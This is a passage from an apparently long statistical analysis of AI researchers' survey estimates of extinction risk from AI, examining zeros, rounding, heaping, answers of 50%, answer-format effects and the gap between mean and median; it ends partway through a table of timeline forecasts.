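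Other researchers who answer zero may think extinction is possible but too unlikely to consider. Similarly, people don't normally consider the chance that lightning will kill them when they walk to the shops, and they might well say zero if asked for it as a percentage.

A zero can also be a small probability rounded down. A researcher who thinks the chance is 0.3% may type 0 because they think the answer should be a whole number, although the extinction questions accepted decimals. Entering decimals is more trouble on the five-outcome question, where the answers must total 100%. A respondent who enters 0.4% for "extremely bad" must also use a decimal for another outcome, for example by changing 30% to 29.6%.

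The five-outcome question can also produce zeros because "extremely bad" is the last of the five boxes. A respondent who works down the list and enters 20%, 40%, 25% and 15% has already reached 100%, and would have to lower an earlier answer to give the last outcome even 2%. If they leave it at zero, the answer may reflect how they filled in the form more than any opinion about extinction. This can't happen on the extinction questions, which is a good reason not to apply the 25% share of zeros to them.

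The 2023 data file could help separate these meanings, because nearly everyone answered both the five-outcome question and an extinction question. A person who gave 0% to "extremely bad" and then 2% to extinction probably didn't mean that extinction was impossible. A person who gave zero both times might have thought extinction impossible or the risk negligible, and only a follow-up question could establish which.

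In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace says she wouldn't be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% meant tiny fractions of a percent. She correctly adds that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. If a quarter of respondents typed 1% but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean on the general question from 16.2% to just under 16%. The geometric mean of odds is far more sensitive to such answers, since a single zero makes it zero.

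### Why evidence can't change a literal zero

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose someone starts with a one-in-a-million estimate that AI will cause human extinction, then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Their estimate rises to about one in 1,000. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 50%.

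Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a probability of zero can never raise it, because evidence multiplies the starting odds, and zero multiplied by 1,000 is still zero. Their estimate would stay at zero even if they saw AI systems seize power stations and weapons factories. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice to reserve probabilities of zero for things that are logically impossible, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

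A person who put the probability at literally zero should also refuse to pay a single cent for a measure guaranteed to prevent extinction by AI, because on their view there is nothing to prevent. Probably few researchers would accept that, or say that no possible discovery could change their minds. Most answers of zero therefore probably mean "very unlikely", although the survey can't confirm this.

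### What a percentage scale hides

If most zeros stand for small positive numbers, it matters how small they are. Suppose one researcher thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% and another thinks it is one in a million. Their answers look identical on a chart marked in percentages, but the first is a thousand times the second. With eight billion people alive, the first amounts to 8 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) and the second to 8,000.

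A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%. Each step is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

The apparent shape of the ESPAI answers depends on whether they are compared in percentage points or in ratios. On the general question, the median is 5% and the inferred quartiles are 1% and 20%. The upper quartile is 15 percentage points from the median and the lower quartile is 4, which is part of the right skew. In ratios, the quartiles are almost equally far from the median, because the upper quartile is four times the median and the lower quartile is a fifth of it. On the 100-year version, the lower quartile of 0.1% is a fiftieth of the median, so the answers stretch further down than up on a logarithmic scale.

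Zero has no position on a logarithmic scale, because repeatedly dividing a positive number by ten never produces zero. Anyone who plots the answers on such a scale must leave out the zeros or choose an arbitrary minimum value for them. Kauk's logarithmic chart places every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of the axis, so it doesn't distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a billion.

Percentages are better than a logarithmic scale for comparing how much harm people expect, since the gap between 5% and 50% involves far more expected deaths than the gap between one in a million and 0.1%. A logarithmic scale is better for seeing how much evidence it would take to bring two people's estimates together, because moving someone from one in a million to 0.1% takes about as much evidence as moving them from 0.1% to 50%.

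### Very small answers in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows the low end more clearly than ESPAI does, because many of its forecasters entered very small fractions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in fields related to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its published data include 163 forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Seven of these, or 4.3%, were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters.

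The other 156 forecasts were spread out as follows.

| Position among the nonzero forecasts | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | about 1 in a million |
| Median | about 1% |
| 95th percentile | about 37% |
| Highest | about 92% |

The lower half of these forecasts are all within one percentage point of zero, but they span nine orders of magnitude, while the upper half span only two. With the highest and lowest 5% removed, the highest remaining forecast is still several hundred thousand times the lowest.

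Some of these very low numbers came after long discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sides had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. But a forecaster can consider the arguments carefully and still have little basis for choosing one in a billion over one in a million. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve soon and usually don't involve such tiny probabilities, and checking whether someone's one-in-a-million forecasts are accurate would take millions of them.

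The specialists in AI were less spread out at the low end. Of the 29 who gave a forecast for 2100, all but two gave a probability between roughly one in 1,000 and near certainty, but their forecasts for extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. Almost everyone would consider extinction much less likely by a short deadline, and people seem to disagree by larger ratios when they estimate very small probabilities. ESPAI's general question has no deadline, so its answers may hide fewer of these differences than answers to a question about the next few years would.

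Most of the tournament's forecasters weren't AI researchers, and they were estimating the probability of extinction by a fixed date. The tournament's 4.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many ESPAI respondents would answer zero after months of thought.

### Asking for "1 in X"

Karger and colleagues also tested, on college graduates rather than AI researchers, whether the format in which people state a probability affects their estimate. When asked for a percentage, respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. According to AI Impacts, respondents to the other version first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost six orders of magnitude lower, or around 1 in 20 million.

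Naming loss of control in ESPAI raised the mean by about a fifth, whereas this change divided the median by something near a million.

The experiment both added examples and changed the answer format from a percentage to "1 in X", so it can't show which change mattered. The examples may have acted as anchors, meaning numbers that people start from and then adjust too little. A respondent who has just read that death by lightning has a 1-in-300,000 chance might decide that human extinction must be even less likely, and pick a larger X. The format alone could have a similar effect, because people mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents. Giving one group the examples with a percentage box, and another the "1 in X" format without examples, would separate the two explanations.

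Asking for percentages can also bias answers. A scale from 0 to 100 has only one whole number between zero and 2%, so someone who feels that extinction is "unlikely but possible" can easily choose a number that is far too high. The low answers in the experiment may be too low, the usual ones may be too high, or both may be true.

### Does 5% really mean 5%?

If AI researchers react to the format as the graduates did, the best-known ESPAI result could be largely an effect of asking for a percentage. Grace's main reply is that a researcher who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1, and probably not 5.

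Grace's argument is a good answer to the worry that respondents have a tiny number in mind and must round it to fit the form. It works less well if they have no number in mind until they take the survey. They may start with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely, which they turn into 5% on one scale and 1 in 20 million on another. The graduates' answers fit this explanation better. If they had believed the probability was 1 in 20 million all along, Grace's argument implies that they should have typed 0 or 1 when asked for a percentage, but their median was 5%, the same as the researchers'.

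Grace also argues from the rest of the distribution. If researchers who answer 5% really believe the chance is less than 1%, it is unclear what answers of 10% or 50% mean, and it would be strange for many researchers to truly believe the chance is above 10% while hardly any believe it is near 5%. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the highest answers, because a person who thinks extinction is as likely as not can write "1 in 2" as easily as 50%. It is less persuasive for answers of 5% and 10%, which could both be much lower if the survey used a different answer format.

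Grace's other evidence is that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. If 5% were a careless mistake, more thought should have lowered it. But some people think a lot about AI because they worry about it, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of thinking. Her stronger argument is that she knows of only one experiment that found the 1-in-X effect, and that nobody has shown its low answers to be more reliable than the usual ones.

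The tournament is better evidence for her view than the argument about typing. Its AI specialists had months to think and could enter any fraction of a percent, as some forecasters did, yet their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%. This small group may have been more worried than AI researchers in general, and its members also answered in percentages. Even so, their answers make it hard to believe that a typical researcher who answers 5% actually thinks the probability is one in a million. The researcher could more easily think it is 1% or 2%.

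## Why answers pile up on round numbers

A researcher who thinks AI has a one-in-sixteen chance of causing extinction is unlikely to type 6.25%. Most would type 5%, and a few might type 10%. When many respondents round like this, their answers pile up on a few numbers, a pattern called heaping. Heaping strongly affects the ESPAI medians because the middle answer is usually a round number.

Grace and colleagues do not report how many people gave each exact answer. Their paper comes closest with a chart of 800 randomly chosen responses to the five-outcome question, with one thin bar per person. Exact counts at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% would require the raw data file. The published medians and percentages still show that heaping occurs, and they set limits on how many people answered exactly 5%.

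### The gap between 5% and 10%

The median answer to the general question in 2023 was 5%, so at least half of respondents answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more. At most 3%, or about 40 of the 1,321 respondents, therefore gave an answer in between, such as 7%.

Without heaping, the gap between 5% and 10% should contain more people. A quarter of respondents lie between the median and the upper quartile, and the upper quartile is somewhere from 19% to 24%. If their answers were evenly spread, about 7% or 8% of all respondents would fall in the gap. A right-skewed distribution would put even more there, because higher answers are rarer.

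The same subtraction gives a limit for each question with a median of 5%.

| Question and wave | Share at 10% or more | Largest possible share between 5% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome, 2022 | 48% | 2% |
| General, 2023 | 47% | 3% |
| 100-year, 2023 | 41% | 9% |
| Five-outcome, 2023 | 38% | 12% |

The upper two limits come from different questions asked in different years, and both show a nearly empty gap. The lower two are too loose to show much.

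In 2023, 57.8% of respondents to the five-outcome question answered 5% or more, and no more than half answered above 5%, so at least 7.8%, or about 211 people, answered exactly 5%. The number could be as high as 540, because 20% of respondents answered at least 5% but less than 10%.

AI Impacts' FAQ gives a similar minimum for the extinction questions. In it, Katja Grace combines the three versions and notes that the answer at the 45th percentile is still 5%, to show that dropouts could not have changed the result much. If everyone between the 45th percentile and the median gave the same answer, at least one respondent in twenty, or about 130 people, typed exactly 5%.

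Another sign of heaping is that the interquartile ranges on the general and loss-of-control questions did not change between 2022 and 2023. With only about 150 people in each 2022 group, chance would usually move the upper quartile by a couple of points. Two exact matches are much less surprising if the quartiles fall on popular answers. The inferred quartiles of 1% and 20% are not further evidence, because the inference assumed that people prefer round numbers.

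Respondents also gave round numbers elsewhere in the survey. Adamczewski lists the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the probabilities that people typed for full automation within various numbers of years. Five of these 18 figures are zeros, which people may give for reasons other than rounding. Eleven of the other 13 are multiples of 5, compared with about one in five of all whole numbers. The exceptions are 2% and 4%.

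### What a rounded 5% can mean

People round their answers on many kinds of scales. *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, a study of how people rate their own health, found that 89% of scores ended in 0 and 9% in 5.

Rounding means giving the same number for every value within some interval. A single answer doesn't show how wide that interval is, because a person who types 5% might be rounding to the nearest 5 or might mean 5% rather than 4% or 6%. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans that asks for the "percent chance" of future events, and found that some people round much more coarsely than others. They proposed inferring how a person rounds from that person's answers to other questions, then replacing each answer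 with the interval it could represent.

Suppose that three researchers all answer 5% on the general question, but their answers elsewhere in the survey differ.

| Other answers from the same person | Apparent rounding | What 5% may mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25%, 40%, 85% | nearest 5 | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| 3%, 12%, 40%, 68% | nearest 1 | 4.5% to 5.5% |
| 0.5%, 12.5%, 40%, 97% | nearest 0.5 | 4.75% to 5.25% |

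The researcher in the top row could more than double their estimate, from 3% to 7%, and still give the same answer. The researcher in the middle row would have to give a different answer if their estimate changed by one percentage point.

This method works well for about half of ESPAI's respondents. The survey asked them for the probability of various AI milestones by fixed future years, so they had at least 15 boxes for percentages before they reached the extinction question. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their main percentages come from the five-outcome question. Those percentages are less informative because they must add up to 100%, so if four of them are multiples of 5, the fifth must be too.

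The method could still overstate the doubt about low answers. In *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) found that about half of the respondents to the Health and Retirement Study rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, while about 5% did the opposite. A person who writes 40% and 70% for likelier events may therefore distinguish between 4% and 5% for an unlikely one. The two unusual figures in Adamczewski's lists, 2% and 4%, fit this pattern. The best way to judge what someone means by 5% is to look at their other low answers.

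Giustinelli and her co-authors also found that people's rounding habits were quite stable between 2002 and 2014, which supports treating rounding as a trait of the person. But AI researchers use numbers at work, so they may round less coarsely than the general population.

If every researcher rounded to the nearest 5, a published median of 5% would mean a true median between 2.5% and 7.5%. This would weaken the claim in Grace and colleagues' discussion that a majority of participants saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or something as severe, because some who answered 5% may believe 3% or 4%. A safer claim is that a majority put the chance at 2.5% or more. This possible error of a few points is far smaller than the one suggested by the "1 in X" experiment.

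### When 50% means "no idea"

Rounding can be so coarse that the answer carries little information. A person who only ever uses 0%, 50% and 100% could answer 50% and mean anything from 25% to 75%. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, argues that it is a mistake to take such answers at face value, because they only make sense as wide intervals.

People who answer 50% may mean that they have no idea. Several surveys had asked people how likely they were to suffer fairly rare misfortunes, such as dying of breast cancer, and found an unexpected spike at 50. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies to find out why. The spike appeared when people had to supply their own number, but vanished when they chose from a scale with the possible answers marked on it. People who believed the chance was 50% could have picked 50% on the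 marked scale too. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people wrote "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea.

The extinction questions use an open box, the format that produced the spike. They also concern an event that has never happened and that many respondents have rarely thought about. So some researchers may well type 50% because they have no idea.

AI researchers may give fewer such answers than respondents to the health surveys did. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) hypothesised that people with little education or numeracy would be especially likely to use 50% this way, and most AI researchers have plenty of both. Some researchers also clearly mean the number. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI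 at about 50%. Someone who publishes that figure under their own name has presumably considered it. But the essay is poor evidence of how anonymous respondents answer the last question of a 16-minute survey.

The two uses of 50% are not always easy to tell apart. A researcher may study the arguments for years, find that they balance, and say 50% because they can't favour either side. That researcher is very unsure but does mean 50%, and should consider even odds on extinction fair. Someone who only means "no idea" might be surprised to hear that they had called extinction as likely as not.

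Even a few of these answers can change the mean or median. If 5% of respondents to the general question typed 50% to mean "no idea", removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% ((16.2 − 0.05 × 50)/0.95) and leave the median at 5%. On the loss-of-control question, removing about 20 such respondents out of 661 would lower the median from 10% to 5%.

Respondents who typed 50% without meaning it could explain part of the gap between the means on the general question (16.2%) and the five-outcome question (9%), since "fifty-fifty" comes to mind less easily when there are five outcomes to fill in. They probably can't explain the whole gap, because that would require nearly 18% of respondents, most of the quarter with the highest answers, to have done this.

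As with answers of zero, comparing each person's two answers would help show who meant 50% as an estimate. A respondent who gave 5% to "extremely bad" and then 50% to extinction was probably expressing ignorance the second time, whereas one who gave 50% both times more likely meant it. Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. ESPAI could add the same follow-up to its extinction questions, or give a random half of respondents a marked scale instead of the box.

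If a survey finds too many 50s, analysts could redistribute the excess across the other answers instead of leaving those people out. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) studied how to do this in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*. For ESPAI, this would require knowing what researchers who say "no idea" would answer if pressed, and nobody has tested that.

### How the median stays still and then jumps

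Heaping on round numbers makes the median jump between those numbers, for example from 5% to 10%, instead of moving gradually. The median stays at 5% as long as more than half of respondents answer 5% or more and fewer than half answer more than 5%.

| | Below 5% | Exactly 5% | 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 38 | 15 | 47 | 5% |
| Ten people move from 10% to 1% | 48 | 15 | 37 | 5% |
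| Instead, four people move from 5% to 10% | 38 | 11 | 51 | 10% |

The median doesn't change when ten people become much less worried, but it doubles when four become slightly more worried. If those four round to the nearest 5%, a rise in their real estimates from 7.4% to 7.6% is enough to change their answers from 5% to 10%.

The bottom row resembles the gap between the general and loss-of-control questions in 2023. The share of answers at 10% or more differed by about four percentage points between the two questions, which was enough to double the median.

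The middle row resembles the five-outcome question, where the share at 10% or more fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023 but the median stayed at 5%. If about a dozen more of the 559 respondents in 2022 had answered 10%, that year's median would have been 10%. AI Impacts would then have reported that the median had doubled since 2016, instead of no change, and the median would have appeared to halve in 2023.

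The median can also move from one round number to another depending on which researchers happen to answer. If 51.4% of all researchers would give 10% or more on the loss-of-control question, a repeat of the survey with another 661 people would have about a one-in-four chance of finding fewer than half who did, in which case the median would most likely drop to 5%. Likewise, if 47% of researchers would have given 10% or more on the general question in 2022, the group of 149 who answered it had about a one-in-four chance of producing a median of 10%. So it was partly luck that neither question's median changed between 2022 and 2023.

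Rounding also makes it hard to compare groups of researchers. Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% on the extinction questions for respondents who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia, and 5% for those who took them in Europe or North America. This gap could reflect a large difference in opinion, or slightly more than half of one group and slightly less than half of the other could have answered 10% or higher. On the five-outcome question, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% for both the Asian and North American groups.

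The median answer to the extinction questions was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the issue and 5% among those who had thought little. Hardly anyone answers 9%, so a median of 9% suggests that the group was almost evenly split between those who answered 10% or more and those who answered less. One or two different answers might have moved the median to 5% or 10%.

### Smoothing the median

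One way to make the median less jumpy is to treat each round answer as an interval, as Manski and Molinari do, and work out where in the interval the middle person would be. If people who answer 5% have real estimates spread evenly between 2.5% and 7.5%, then

smoothed median = 2.5 + 5 × (50 − share below 5%) / (share at 5%)

On the five-outcome question in 2023, 42.2% of people answered below 5% and 20% answered from 5% to just under 10%. If we count everyone in the second group as answering 5%, the smoothed median is 2.5 + 5 × 7.8/20, or about 4.5%.

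The other estimates in the table below need an extra assumption, because the published results don't include every share. For the 2022 five-outcome question and the 2023 general question, the ranges assume that between 25% and 42% of people answered below 5%. For the loss-of-control question, the interval is 7.5% to 12.5%, and the estimate assumes that at least a tenth of people answered 10%.

| Question and wave | Published median | Smoothed median |
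|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome, 2022 | 5% | 6.5% to 7.1% |
| Five-outcome, 2023 | 5% | 4.5% |
| General, 2023 | 5% | 6% to 7% |
| Loss-of-control, 2023 | 10% | about 8% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the smoothed figures for the five-outcome question fall by two points or more, a drop that does not appear in the published medians. Smoothing also narrows the difference between the general and loss-of-control questions from five points to one or two.

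These figures are rough. The formula treats answers of 3% and 4% as below 2.5%, and it assumes that everyone who answers 5% rounds to the nearest 5. Researchers who round more finely near zero, as about half of the older Americans did, may mean almost exactly 5%, so the smoothing overstates the uncertainty in their answers. The direction of the changes is more reliable than the exact figures because it follows from the shares of answers at 10% or more, which don't depend on how people round within the interval.

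## The minority who give high probabilities

In 2016, 3% of the researchers who answered the five-outcome question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more. By 2022 the share was 9%, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The median, the survey's best-known summary figure, was 5% both times and so did not reflect this increase.

### The share at 50% or more in each wave

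In the 2023 survey, one in ten respondents gave a probability of 25% or more, but Grace and colleagues don't report the share who gave 50% or more. The mean of 9% helps to narrow down that share. The 20% of respondents who answered from 5% to 10% and the 28% who answered from 10% to 25% contributed at least 0.2 × 5 + 0.28 × 10, or 3.8 points, to the mean.

If 9% of respondents had still answered 50% or more, they would have added at least 4.5 points to the mean, and the rest of the top tenth at least another quarter of a point. The lowest possible mean would then be 8.55%, just under the mean of 9%. For the mean to be that low, almost everyone would have to be at the bottom of their band, with hardly any answers of 15% or 20%, and nearly all of the most worried people would have to say exactly 50%, which is very hard to believe.

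More realistically, the three lower bands might have averaged 1%, 5% and 13%. They would then contribute about 5.1 points, leaving 3.9 for the top tenth, whose average would be 39%. In that case, at most about 6% of all respondents gave 50% or more. The share would be nearer 3% if those respondents averaged 65% and the rest of the top tenth averaged 30%.

| Wave | Answers | Share at 50% or more |
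|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 350 | 3% |
| 2022 | 559 | 9% |
| 2023 | 2,704 | roughly 3% to 6% (estimate) |

So the share probably rose and then fell back. The timing is surprising because Grace and colleagues ran the 2022 survey between June and August, before the launch of ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey in October, after ChatGPT and two widely signed public letters about AI safety. If the publicity had led many more researchers to expect disaster, the share should have risen in 2023. Like the fall in the five-outcome mean, this fall may not mean that researchers changed their minds. AI Impacts doesn't include any of these shares in its announcement of the 2024 results.

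### How much of this could be chance

A small share of a small sample can change a lot because of who happens to answer. The usual 95% margin of error for a share is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of answers. The table gives the margin in percentage points for the group sizes in ESPAI.

| Answers | Example | Share of 3% | Share of 10% | Share of 25% |
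|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | General, 2022 | ±2.7 | ±4.8 | ±7.0 |
| 559 | Five-outcome, 2022 | ±1.4 | ±2.5 | ±3.6 |
| 661 | Loss-of-control, 2023 | ±1.3 | ±2.3 | ±3.3 |
| 1,321 | General, 2023 | ±0.9 | ±1.6 | ±2.3 |
| 2,704 | Five-outcome, 2023 | ±0.6 | ±1.1 | ±1.6 |

The margin of error for the difference between two survey waves is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the rise from 3% (about 11 of 350 people) to 9% (about 50 of 559), that margin is about three points, so the six-point rise is well outside what chance would produce.

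The margin of error for the fall between 2022 and 2023 is about 2.5 points. The estimated fall of three to six points exceeds this, though only just at the lower end, and the estimate depends on the averages assumed for each band. A count from the data file would show whether the fall exceeds the margin.

On the extinction questions, the surveys could detect only a large change between 2022 and 2023 in the share of people giving high probabilities. If 12% of people gave 50% or more on the general question in 2023, the 2022 share could have been 8% or 16% without being clearly different. Changes at the 90% threshold are even harder to detect, because 3% of 149 people is four or five. These margins also account only for chance, not for the possibility that worried researchers were more likely to respond.

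### High answers on the extinction questions

The published quartiles for 2023 set bounds on the share of respondents who gave a probability of 25% or more. On the general and 100-year questions, the upper quartile was at most 25%, so at most about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. On the loss-of-control question, it was at least 29%, so at least a quarter did.

The share of researchers who answered 50% or more is harder to determine. In Kauk's comparison with language models, the 95th percentile of researchers' answers to the general question was 70%, so about one in twenty answered 70% or higher. The share at 50% or more lies somewhere between that 5% and the 25% above the upper quartile.

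One way to narrow the range is to make up sets of round-number answers and see which ones reproduce the published mean, standard deviation, quartiles and share at 10% or more. This set of 100 answers works for the general question:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 53 |
| 10% to 20% | 25 |
| 25% to 40% | 8 |
| Exactly 50% | 7 |
| 70% to 100% | 7 |

Other sets of answers also fit, but those that look at all natural have about 10 to 15 people at 50% or more. The same exercise gives roughly 9% to 13% for the 100-year version and 12% to 17% for the loss-of-control version. These ranges are reconstructions, and the true counts could fall outside them if researchers answered in an unusual pattern.

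Even so, they are well above the 3% to 6% estimated for the five-outcome question, which nearly all the same people answered. If both estimates are right, at least two in five of those who gave extinction 50% or more had given less than 50% to an "extremely bad" outcome earlier in the survey. Some of them may have typed 50% to mean that they didn't know. Whatever the reason, the share of researchers who think doom is at least as likely as not depends on the question, even within one wave of the survey.

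### Why "heavy tail" is the wrong term

In statistics, "heavy-tailed" describes quantities that have no upper limit and whose extreme values become rare more slowly than they would under exponential decline. The term doesn't strictly fit this distribution, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

In an exponential distribution, each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount, the share of cases above it falls by the same factor. If 10% of cases exceed 100 and 1% exceed 200, then 0.1% exceed 300, and only one in ten billion exceeds 1,000. In a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution that economists often use for wealth, the share falls by the same factor each time the threshold is multiplied by a fixed amount. If 10% of cases exceed 100 and 1% exceed 1,000, then 0.1% exceed 10,000. Enormous values are rare but common enough to matter, and one billionaire can have more wealth than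 everyone else in a sample combined.

The distribution of answers is strongly right-skewed but not heavy-tailed, because probabilities stop at 100%. One more answer of 100% to the general question in 2023 would have raised the mean by about 0.06 points, and the standard deviation can't exceed 50 points however people answer. With heavy-tailed data, the average can vary widely from sample to sample, even when the samples are large, whereas the mean on the general question has an ordinary 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points.

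Odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 99.9% is 999 to 1, so the survey answers could have a heavy tail when converted to odds. But any answer of 100% has infinite odds, and there are too few answers near 100% to show much about the shape of that tail.

### The upper end in percentages and in log-odds

On a logarithmic scale of the odds, moving the same distance always takes equally strong evidence. The table uses base-10 logarithms, so one unit is a tenfold change in the odds.

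| Answer | Odds | Log-odds | Distance from the 5% median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 | −1.72 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 | −0.72 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.28 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −0.60 | +0.68 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | +1.28 |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | +0.37 | +1.65 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +0.95 | +2.23 |

An answer of 50% is 45 percentage points from the median of 5%, while an answer of 0.1% is only 4.9 points from it. In log-odds, however, 0.1% is further from the median. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 would move the median researcher up to 50%, but moving them down to 0.1% would take a ratio of about 53 in the other direction.

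On this scale, the right skew on the general question therefore mostly disappears and may reverse, so unusually high answers are no more extreme than unusually low ones. The top twentieth of answers start 1.65 units above the median. The bottom twentieth are at least that far below it if they are 0.12% or less, which they probably are, since at least about a twentieth of the researchers answered zero or nearly zero.

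### Separate camp or gradual decline?

If researchers formed two groups, a large one that thinks extinction unlikely and a small one that thinks it probable, their answers would have a second peak high on the scale, with a dip before it.

The 2022 chart can make the people who gave high probabilities look like a separate group, because sorting puts their answers next to each other whether or not they form a cluster. The chart has one column for each person, in order of the probability they gave to the worst outcome, and AI Impacts points out a "new big black bar of doom at the end". A gap between two groups would appear as a sudden step from, say, 20% to 60%, and many answers at the same number would appear as a flat stretch.

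The 2023 figures for the five-outcome question look more like a decline. Each percentage point between 5% and 10% had, on average, about 4 respondents in every 100. The average was about 1.9 between 10% and 25%, 0.2 between 25% and 50%, and 0.1 from 50% upward. The last two figures use the estimated share at 50% or more. The figures show no sign of a second peak, although bands this wide could hide a small one at, for example, 90%.

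There is probably a spike at exactly 50%, since people favour round numbers and some answer 50% when they have no idea. That spike alone wouldn't show that there is a distinct camp of researchers who give high probabilities. A better test would leave out the answers of exactly 50% and check whether more people answered between 55% and 95% than between 25% and 45%.

### What else these respondents expect

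The charts of individual answers also show the probabilities each person gave to the other four outcomes. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, published the first such chart, for the 2016 wave, with columns ordered roughly from optimists to pessimists. The 2023 paper has a similar chart, and Grace and colleagues observe that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. Among "net pessimists", who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

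AI Impacts goes further and says that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". The 59% is fairly weak support for this, because a 5% chance is not much of a high hope and 41% of the pessimists gave less than that. Most net pessimists are also probably outside the minority who give high probabilities of extinction, since a person can be a net pessimist by giving 40% to "on balance bad" and very little to extinction.

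Two researchers who each put 50% on the worst outcome would both count among the 9% in 2022, but they can hold very different beliefs about the other outcomes. One might put 40% on "extremely good" because they think advanced AI will either transform human life or end it, while another might put 40% on "on balance bad".

The 2022 averages can help tell these two apart. On average, respondents gave 24% to "extremely good", 26% to "on balance good", 18% to "more or less neutral" and 17% to "on balance bad". Someone who gave 50% to the worst outcome and divided the rest in those proportions would give about 14% to "extremely good". If the minority who gave the worst outcome a high probability typically gave "extremely good" more than that, they see AI as a gamble between extremes. If they gave it much less, they are gloomier about AI in general.

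Readers also can't tell from a high answer what the person wants done about the risk. Grace noted about the 2016 results that someone who thinks an extremely bad outcome is very likely might think the situation is hopeless and so not support safety research.

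## Why the mean is far above the median, and which to report

Most of the mean comes from the minority who give high probabilities, who hardly affect the median. On the general extinction question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The 20 invented answers below, in percent, show how this happens. Their summary statistics are close to those of the 1,321 real answers.

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 50, 70, 80

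| | Invented group | General question, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.15% | 16.2% |
| Standard deviation | 23.1 points | 23 points |
| Quartiles | 1% and 20% | 1% and 20% (inferred) |
| Share at 10% or more | 45% | 47% |
| Share at 50% or more | 15% | about 10% to 15% (estimate) |
| Share at zero | 15% | about 5% to 25% (estimate) |

The 20 answers add up to 323, so their mean is 16.15%. The four highest (30%, 50%, 70% and 80%) add up to 230, or 71% of the total. The eight answers of 3% or less add up to only 8. Without the top four, the mean would be 5.8%.

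The mean is far above the median because the median, 5%, is close to the bottom of the scale. An answer can be at most 5 points below the median but up to 95 points above it. In this group of 20 people, eight answered below the median, by a total of 32 points, and nine answered above it, by a total of 255. Dividing the 223-point difference by 20 puts the mean 11.15 points above the median.

Fourteen of the 20 gave an answer below the mean of 16%, so the mean is a poor description of a typical member of the group.

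### The same gap in forecasts of dates

Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 wave covers only the questions about when AI will reach various milestones, not those about extinction or whether AI's effects will be good or bad, so it gives no estimates of risk. But half of the respondents answered the timeline questions with probabilities, and he gives the median and mean of each set of answers.

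| Milestone | Within | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every occupation | 10 years | 0% | 6.0% |
| | 20 years | 2% | 12.3% |
| | 50 years | 10% | 24.7% |
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 10 years | 10% | 18.3% |
| | 20 years | 30% | 34.7% |
| | 40 years | 50% | 54.6% |

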